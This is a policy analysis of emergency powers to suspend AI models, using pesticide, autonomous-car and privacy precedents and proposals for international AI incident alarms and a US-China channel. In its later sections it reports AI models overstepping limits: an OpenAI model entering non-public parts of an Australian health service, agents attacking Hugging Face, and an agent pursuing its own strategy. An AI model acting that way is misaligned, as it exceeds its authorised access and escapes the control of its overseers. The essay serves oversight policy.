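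Growers in the Pacific Northwest had no substitute for dinoseb and continued to challenge the EPA. Pesticide law didn't let them demand a hearing of their own, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Love v. Thomas* (1988). They asked the EPA to reconsider, and it refused for peas and beans on 1 April 1987, when the growing season was already starting. Two days later they sued, predicting $39.2 million in lost crops. After a two-day hearing, a judge let them use dinoseb under twelve conditions. One condition barred women under 45 from taking any part in applying it, which farmworkers' unions attacked as discrimination.

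The appeals court agreed that judges could review the order. It also held that the EPA was wrong to ignore regional losses that looked minor nationally, but it reversed part of the judgment, according to the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition*. The EPA cancelled dinoseb permanently in June 1988 and let farmers use up existing stocks under restrictions. The court upheld that decision in full in *Northwest Food Processors Association v. Reilly*.

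Farmworkers asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling on judicial review because they feared it would "inhibit the Agency from using its emergency powers at all". The government agreed that the ruling was wrong but called the fear speculative. The EPA's next emergency suspension, of the weedkiller DCPA, came nearly 40 years later (Crowell & Moring, *EPA’s First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA*). That gap makes the workers' fear look less speculative than it did in 1989, although the ruling was probably only one reason for the gap, since manufacturers often withdraw a product once the EPA raises concerns.

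DCPA also shows how slow an emergency order can be. In 2013 the EPA asked AMVAC, the manufacturer, for safety studies, including a crucial thyroid study due in 2016. AMVAC delivered it in 2022, after the EPA threatened to suspend the product for missing data. The agency issued the emergency order in August 2024. Pregnant workers bore the risk throughout those years, so a firm deadline for the study would have protected them better than any emergency power.

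On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had not shown officials the video of the dragging. Cruise said it had. A law firm hired by the company later found that staff had tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and had not told officials what it showed. The suspension had no end date. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

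The Cruise order was based on evidence of actual harm, but the dispute over the video may have mattered just as much. A regulator that can't trust a company's account of one crash has little basis for judging whether its other cars are safe. AI developers could also lose a regulator's trust if they describe an incident selectively.

Italy's data protection authority acted on much less urgent grounds. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, citing missing privacy information, no clear legal basis for training on personal data, and no age checks. OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT. The authority published a list of conditions on 11 April, and the service returned on 28 April with new privacy notices, a way to object to the use of data for training, and an age check. The list was probably the most useful part of the procedure, since OpenAI then knew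 what would end the order. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 and the company said it would appeal, but this was far too late to affect the four-week suspension.

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority gave the Chinese company DeepSeek 20 days to answer questions about its chatbot. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority restricted DeepSeek's use of Italian users' data two days after asking the questions. Giving a company a chance to answer first doesn't have to cause much delay, especially when the company refuses to cooperate.

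Cruise, AMVAC and the dinoseb manufacturers did not ask a court to overturn the emergency orders against them. A company may forgo an appeal because it expects to lose or because it needs the same regulator's goodwill for its other products, so its failure to appeal is weak evidence that the order was right.

### Who has to prove what

In the Chicago case, officials had to prove the danger only if the owner sued. The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to support a provisional order with evidence at a hearing. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a finding that an incident has occurred but doesn't assign the burden of proof on appeal.

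The government should have to prove that an AI system is dangerous, rather than the developer having to prove that it is safe. It is reasonable to ask a pesticide manufacturer to prove safety again when doubts arise, because the law already required it to show that the product was acceptably safe before selling it. US developers don't need a licence to release a model, so an emergency order may be the first time anyone has asked them to prove safety. It is also nearly impossible to prove that a model has no dangerous jailbreak.

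The developer holds most of the evidence, so a law could let the court assume the worst about any logs the developer refuses to produce. The law could also require stronger proof for longer shutdowns. A reasonable belief that the danger is real might justify the first three days, but officials who want to keep a model offline for months should have to show that the danger is more likely than not to be real.

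"Imminent" needs a definition too. In *Love v. Thomas*, a danger counted as imminent if serious harm was likely before the ordinary procedure, which took a year or two, could finish. For an emergency suspension, the EPA considered only the harm likely in the shorter time needed for a hearing on the suspension itself. This approach would suit AI well because it depends on what could happen while officials follow the slower procedure.

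### Stays and the 48-hour appeal

Under US pesticide law, if the EPA plans an ordinary suspension, the manufacturer has five days to request a hearing, and the request automatically keeps the product on sale until the agency decides. An emergency suspension takes effect at once and continues during the hearing. An AI law could copy this, so that officials who didn't claim an emergency would have to wait for the outcome of any requested hearing before suspending a system.

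The AI Kill Switch Act provides only an emergency procedure. Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft, a developer has 48 hours to ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force meanwhile. The secretary must answer within five days, or the request fails. The developer can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, and the text does not require it to wait for the secretary's answer first.

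The Supreme Court accepted the same five-day period for coal mines. But this bill has no equivalent of the 30-day expiry, so an order could continue indefinitely unless the secretary or a court ended it. The 48-hour limit is also tight, because in those two days the developer has to carry out the order, preserve the weights and usage records, and notify its users. It could easily miss the deadline or send a weak request before its engineers understood what had happened.

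Treating silence as a refusal stops the secretary from blocking an appeal by doing nothing, but it also lets the secretary avoid giving reasons, which leaves the judges with little to review. An appeals court is poorly placed to gather the missing information, because it normally works from written records and doesn't hear witnesses. In *Love v. Thomas*, the Ninth Circuit noted that Congress had sent review of emergency pesticide orders to trial courts, which can take evidence, when there had been no agency hearing. Lieu's bill would do better to do the same.

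An automatic stay of an emergency order would be dangerous, since any developer could switch its model back on by filing an appeal. A judge should be able to grant a stay after looking at the evidence. The judge could also stay only part of the order, for instance by restoring access for hospitals while the public version remained off.

### Secret evidence and technical judgment

Officials may be unwilling to reveal evidence of a danger if it came from a spy or an intercepted message. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) raised a similar problem after President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it, but that the government could withhold the classified evidence.

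That minimum would not be enough if the classified part contained the jailbreak itself. Britain uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret material and argue for the excluded party. Once they have seen it, they generally can't discuss the case with that party without permission. This works badly for technical evidence because a lawyer can't tell whether a prompt produces working attack code. It would be better to give two or three of the developer's engineers security clearance in advance. Often the sensitive part will be how the government got the prompt, so officials could hand over the prompt and keep the source secret.

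Judges also have to decide how far to trust the government's technical claims. In *Love v. Thomas* the appeals court said that a judge may hear outside evidence to check whether an agency considered the relevant factors, but may not decide whether its choice was wise. That limit is sensible for AI because a judge who knows little about neural networks can still tell whether officials tested the safeguards or considered the effect on hospitals.

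How much a judge defers to officials should depend on how the officials reached their view. If CAISI's testers ran the model for two days and recorded their findings, the judge has good reason to accept their assessment. A minister who acted without consulting them has no special expertise to defer to. In an emergency, there may be no time for tests before the order. The judge could then accept limited evidence for the first few days and ask for test results before letting the order continue.

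### Paying for mistakes

The Chicago ruling depended partly on the owner's right to sue the inspectors for damages. Today such a suit would rarely succeed against federal officials, who have broad immunity. The law that lets people sue the US government for wrongful acts also excludes most decisions that involve official discretion. A developer that wins its appeal may get its model back but no compensation, so a quick hearing is more important than it was in 1908.

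Compensating developers for wrongful orders would be fairer and make them less afraid to report problems, but it is hard to decide which orders were wrong. If officials correctly act whenever the chance of disaster reaches 10 percent, about nine in ten orders will be false alarms. At $150 million for each three-day suspension, compensating developers for every false alarm would cost $1.35 billion per real emergency.

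Pesticide law offers a compromise. The US government used to compensate both manufacturers and farmers for stocks of suspended pesticides. In 1988 Congress largely ended the payments to manufacturers but kept them for farmers and other users. The equivalent for AI would be to reimburse hospitals and small businesses for switching systems, and to pay developers only if officials had no reasonable basis for the order when they issued it. A levy on frontier developers could fund the payments to customers, so officials wouldn't have to consider their own budget when deciding whether to act.

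### The free speech objection

The rule in *Ewing* applies where "only property rights" are at stake, so developers have good reason to argue that a suspension also restricts speech. US courts are very hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that stop speech in advance. Mark and Scher note that the government must show that a publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to block it outright.

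They think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights, because engineers write and discuss algorithms, whereas weights are mainly instructions to a machine. They also expect courts to protect what people write with a model as those people's own speech. Readers have rights too, and the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda. A suspension could therefore violate users' rights even if the model has none.

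The government can reply that it is stopping conduct, not speech. Although an agent breaks into a network by producing text, the break-in isn't an opinion. Courts have often upheld limits on software, including files that help people make untraceable guns, because of what the software does. Users can also say the same things with another model or without one.

This reply is convincing for hacking agents but weaker for a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon, because the chatbot's danger lies in its words. An order that blocked only such answers would restrict speech by its content, so courts would require it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A narrow order could then face a stricter test than a complete shutdown, although the shutdown silences far more people. Mark and Scher think the government could still win. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist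 groups even peaceful skills, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

Courts are more tolerant of licensing schemes that have clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and that make the government justify a refusal. Mark and Scher list these features for licences to release a model, but they are also a good test of emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act has a defined trigger but keeps a developer out of the ordinary courts for up to 45 days. The AI Kill Switch Act allows access to a court from the first day, but the incidents it covers are so broad that a judge might not consider them a clear standard.

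In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The justices accepted that the law might burden the speech of TikTok's 170 million American users, but found that the national security reasons justified it. The ruling would help the government defend an order suspending an AI model. But Congress had debated the TikTok law and given the company 270 days to comply, and the courts ruled before the deadline. An official who suspends a model overnight can't point to any of those protections, which is another reason the first order should last only a short time.

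### Customers and people at risk

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, only the developer can ask for reconsideration or go to court. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June order, could do neither under the Act. The dinoseb growers needed a manufacturer's consent to sue, and they had to start their case from the beginning five months after the manufacturers had withdrawn from their own hearing.

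The Justice Department reasonably objected to letting users reopen such a case. Nobody can force a manufacturer to keep making a pesticide, so a user may win the right to buy something that is no longer for sale. The same is true of a model whose developer no longer offers it. Customers could also act as proxies for a developer that wants to challenge an order a second time.

Customers usually need less than a ruling that the model is safe. A hospital, for example, may only need three weeks to move its records to another system. Officials could let customers apply for temporary access under conditions, and answer applications from essential services within a day or two. The EPA had already relaxed the dinoseb suspension for some other crops, and the trial judge modeled the growers' twelve conditions on those terms. Too many exemptions would defeat the order, so each applicant should have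 to show that it has no safe substitute and can control who uses the model.

People whom a model endangers are in a weaker position, because they need somebody to challenge the failure to issue an order. US courts generally presume that they can't review an agency's decision not to act, a rule the Supreme Court set out in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Someone who fears a future cyberattack would also struggle to show the specific, imminent injury that federal courts require to hear a case.

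In the case of the insecticide DDT, judges made US officials decide whether it was an imminent hazard, without declaring it one themselves. Environmental groups asked the government to suspend DDT in 1969, and officials made no decision. The appeals court in Washington ruled in 1970 that delay could amount to a refusal, which judges could review. In 1971, it ordered the government to begin cancellation proceedings and to reconsider a suspension. The EPA banned most uses in 1972.

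An AI law could give government testers, licensed verifiers and representatives of people at risk a similar right to submit evidence and ask for an order. The official would have to reply in writing within, say, three days, so an official who dismissed a serious warning would have to explain why before anyone was hurt. A court could then review whether the official had considered the evidence, but could not itself shut down the model. Competitors would try to use this procedure against each other, and officials might issue weak orders to avoid being sued. Requiring applicants to disclose their funding and present a specific incident or test result would reduce both problems.

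## Open-weight and foreign systems, and international declarations

An emergency order can stop a model only if officials can reach someone who can switch it off. In June 2026 that was easy, because Anthropic controlled access to Fable 5. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights, so anyone may have a copy. A foreign developer may be able to switch off its model but can refuse.

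### Whom an order can reach

| | Only the developer runs the model | The weights are public | The model runs abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can stop it for everyone | Can close its own service but can't recall copies | Can ignore the order unless it has staff, assets or customers in the country |
| Cloud provider | Can cut off the computers as a last resort | Can refuse customers who run the model | Must obey if it is domestic, but may not if it is foreign |
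| Hosting site | Has nothing to remove | Can remove the download | Can remove the app or download if the site is domestic |
| User | Loses access | Can keep running a copy | Can often connect through another country |

Even a model that never leaves its developer's control can be available through several channels. Anthropic, for example, also sells its Claude models through Amazon's and Google's clouds, so officials would have to check that access had ended there too.

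In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its model R1. If officials had found a dangerous ability in R1 a month later, DeepSeek could have closed its own app and hosting sites such as Hugging Face could have removed the weights. That would have stopped many casual users, but some copies would almost certainly have survived. If 100 copies are online and each removal request has an independent 95 percent chance of success, the chance of removing them all is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. Similarly, in 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on a file-sharing network about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. Meta had some copies taken down, but others kept circulating.

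Cloud providers are a better target because large models need expensive hardware. R1's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and an Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so the full model needs at least five chips. Most people would have to rent them, and a cloud company could refuse to rent them out. But the company would first have to know what its customers were running, and many would not want it to inspect that. Also, if each weight is compressed to half a byte, the model needs only three chips, with some loss of quality.

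A government could also ban people from using an open-weight model. Hospitals and banks would obey but criminals wouldn't, so the ban would mostly affect legitimate users, including some who use the model to defend networks. The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to modified versions, but that doesn't help against unknown users who have altered their own copies.

Italy's 2025 order against DeepSeek shows that action against a foreign company's app can leave its model available elsewhere. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Microsoft had added DeepSeek's R1 model to its own cloud a day before the order. Microsoft's hosting hardly mattered in a dispute over privacy, but the order would have achieved very little if the model itself had been dangerous.

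A country can also suffer harm from a foreign model that it has no power to stop. OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The company reported no evidence that the model accessed individual patients' records. If the model had continued, Australia could have blocked its traffic, but it would have needed OpenAI or the US government to shut the model down. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) warns that no country could manage a major incident involving copies spread across borders without cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

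In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for an international "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions needed to monitor and restrict dangerous AI. They would like it to lead eventually to a worldwide halt on frontier development. This would deal with foreign models far better than a national order, but they accept that it would be difficult to implement. Governments would have to agree to monitor each other's data centres, and weights that somebody had already copied would still be hard to find.

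### What officials can do when a shutdown is impossible

Officials can still warn likely victims and help them fix their systems. If an open-weight model is good at exploiting a particular flaw, the warning should name the affected software and the fix. The help has to include money and staff, because organisations often leave known flaws unfixed. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited two months later, but the attack still disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

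Some dangers cannot be fixed with software. If a model helps people make a biological weapon, officials can ask companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more strictly and ask laboratories to watch for unusual infections. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, suggests that bodies such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons could share information and help countries agree on how to assess such threats.

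Limits on hosting are worth trying even though they won't stop all copying. They allow time for repairs and make the model harder to find for people with little skill, who may be the ones it helps most. But publicity about a takedown can attract people who want a copy, so officials would do best to approach the main hosting sites and cloud companies together before announcing anything.

They would also need to have arranged this in advance. In their pilot, Mengesha and colleagues judged that without active preparation, governments could rarely use the rated powers in time, especially those involving private AI infrastructure. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 powers, none of which had a substitute. If that is roughly right, a government that can shut down a developer but can't reach a cloud company at night has a serious gap in its preparations.

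The best time to act on an open-weight model is before its developer publishes it. Suppose a 30-day hold for testing costs $1 million a day, the model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm without the hold, and testing would prevent half of that harm. The hold would cost $30 million and prevent $50 million of harm on average. Supporters of open models can reply that publication lets outsiders find flaws, gives poorer countries access and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. Those are good reasons to keep the hold short. A hold also wouldn't stop a foreign developer from publishing its own model.

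### Hospitals, security teams and other dependent users

Stopping a widely used model can do damage that continues after officials lift the order. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and led hospitals to postpone operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time. Suspending an AI model wouldn't break computers, but software that relies on the model could fail just as suddenly.

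An emergency order meant to reduce hacking could briefly make it easier. If the order takes a security team's model offline during an attack, the team loses a tool for finding flaws, while the attackers can switch to an open-weight model.

Officials could reduce both kinds of damage by phasing the order:

1. The developer immediately disables the dangerous ability, if it can do so separately, and cuts off new and anonymous accounts.
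2. Within a day, it moves ordinary customers to an earlier model.
3. Essential services on a list drawn up beforehand keep monitored access for a fixed period, say two weeks, while they switch.

Exemptions can change whether an order is worth issuing. In the earlier example, a suspension costs $50 million a day and prevents half of a $1 billion harm, so a ten-day order breaks even only if the harm is certain. If essential services bear 60 percent of the cost, and exempting them gives up 2 percent of the protection, the order costs $200 million and would prevent $490 million of harm. It is then worth issuing if the chance of the harm is above about 41 percent.

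The figures depend on exempt users being safe, but an attacker could steal a hospital's login. Large institutions are also more likely than small clinics to get exemptions. Exemptions make little sense if the model itself is out of control, because every exemption keeps it running.

Hospitals can prepare by testing a second model and practising switching to it. An open-weight model on the hospital's own computers may be a good backup, because nobody can turn it off remotely. It might be less accurate, so staff would need to know in advance which tasks it could safely take over.

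### Proposals for an international AI alarm

National orders alone can't deal with a danger that crosses borders, so several writers want a system for declaring international AI emergencies, like the WHO's for public health. The legal scholar Truby's TIME essay, *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, draws on his research into disaster law and earlier global emergencies. He defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event, caused by AI, that risks severe harm across borders and "outstrips any single country's capacity to cope".

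This is stricter than WHO's definition, which requires only that an event might need a coordinated response. But Truby would also include events where governments only suspect AI involvement. That is sensible, because the early signs of an AI emergency could look like an ordinary outage, and investigators might take weeks to find the cause.

Truby wants the United Nations to run the system without creating a new agency. It would work roughly like this:

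1. Each country names a contact point that is open day and night.
2. Companies and governments report incidents through compatible systems, within minutes if possible.
3. A UN coordinator, with technical experts, compares the reports with agreed triggers and a severity scale, and quickly convenes governments.
4. Governments choose from measures they have already prepared, such as slowing high-risk AI services or running critical infrastructure by hand.

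They would also keep a way to communicate without the internet, such as authenticated radio. The essay doesn't settle which official would declare the emergency. The UN Secretary-General is an obvious candidate and could take advice from the 40-member scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly created in 2025. But the panel's job is to write yearly assessments, so it would need new rules before it could advise within hours.

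*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, from the National University of Singapore, favors a new international agency that would support common standards for testing and incident reporting but not license every model. A permanent staff would probably build up more expertise than a coordinator who borrows experts in a crisis, but the agency would take years to negotiate.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes much stronger measures, including halting the deployment of models, suspending risky experiments and freezing financial flows. It cites WHO's Emergency Committee as a precedent, but that committee only gives advice, so countries would have to give the AI body powers they have never given WHO.

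### What should trigger the alarm

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for when an incident needs an international response. Three events would trigger one even if nobody had been hurt yet: a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, somebody steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model. The intrusion that OpenAI found on 4 July would probably have met these criteria, a week before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

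The group tried its criteria on ten incidents. Five warranted international coordination, two warranted a lower-level alert, and three needed no international response. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. They were harder to apply to harms that build up from many small cases, such as the fake sexual images that the chatbot Grok produced at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The group proposes assessing related incidents together and, for continuing harms, responding when the rate changes abnormally. An emergency alarm is probably the wrong tool for most continuing harms, because the alarm might never end.

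The term "loss of control" is also open to dispute. Loss of control is supposed to trigger the highest response, but in the test, an incident in which an autonomous agent pursued its own strategy received only an alert. Governments would need to agree beforehand on how to classify such cases, or the country whose company was responsible would argue for the lower level.

### Objections to an international alarm

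Governments might hide AI incidents, as they have hidden outbreaks for fear of trade bans. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Other countries could not detect an accident inside an AI company this way. But when a model attacks outsiders, its victims can report it, and they may do so first. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own models. The coordinator should therefore accept reports from victims and cloud companies as well as governments, though incidents that stay inside a company would remain easy to hide.

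Most leading developers are in the United States and China, so some people think a global system is unnecessary and others think it is hopeless. Together, those two governments can stop nearly any frontier model without the UN, but the UN can't make them agree, and either can veto a binding resolution in the Security Council. President Trump said on 19 November that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while President Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

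Other countries would still benefit from a warning, since they have hospitals to protect, software to repair, and data centres that might be running copies of the model. To be useful to them, the warning must not depend on the consent of the developer's government, just as the WHO can declare a health emergency without the affected country's consent.

An alarm that binds nobody could also give a false sense of security. Most governments waited after WHO's warning in early 2020, which supports this objection. Countries could, however, attach binding consequences to the alarm in their own laws, such as automatically requiring domestic developers to preserve their logs and check their models for the same problem. The vaccine contracts of 2009 worked similarly and left governments with stocks they didn't need, so the automatic steps should be cheap and easy to reverse.

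Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that global cooperation looks nearly impossible now and may become feasible only in a crisis. Chernobyl gives some support for this. Five months after the disaster, countries adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, helped by an existing international atomic agency that could host the talks. Five months would be far too long in an AI emergency, but a draft text and a list of contacts prepared in advance would shorten the delay.

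### China's planning for AI emergencies

China has put AI into its national emergency planning more explicitly than many countries. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as dangers to monitor and prevent, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

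TC260, a national standards committee, issued more detailed guidance in September 2025. The guidance sorts security incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity, and covers preparation, early warning, response and recovery. It also recommends that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs. Providers of services to the public that could influence opinion must already register their models and pass a security assessment before release.

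These rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. The paper recommends that China make catastrophic-risk tests and danger thresholds compulsory. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary version in July 2025, with "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. The registration rules also focus on services for the public, so they are a weak check on internal use.

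Chinese officials could probably stop a domestic company's service easily. In July 2021 the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after the company listed its shares in New York, and the app didn't return until January 2023. That speed would help in an emergency, but a company with no practical way to contest an order can be kept out of app stores for a long time, as Didi was. But once a Chinese developer has published a model's weights, neither the Chinese nor the US government can recall them.

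A written plan is the easiest part of preparation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses whether countries have one and whether their agencies have clear arrangements for working together, have held exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, and have handled real incidents.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue under their trade talks in September 2026, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. During Xi's state visit that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council called it AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

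US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US and China would share testing methods through their AI dialogue, and that a direct channel would let them warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the dialogue as due that month.

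As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what would happen after a warning. Christopher LaRoche pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The channel is therefore worth having even if neither side ever shuts down a model at the other's request, because a quick message that an agent has escaped and was not sent deliberately could prevent retaliation.

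Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls for the two governments to agree on which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what happens if one of them fails to report. Agreeing on consequences will be hardest, since neither is likely to accept a penalty. The governments could begin with two of Gomez and colleagues' triggers, stolen weights and loss of control, and require only a first message within 24 hours. Either government might still not report a theft if it suspected the other of it.
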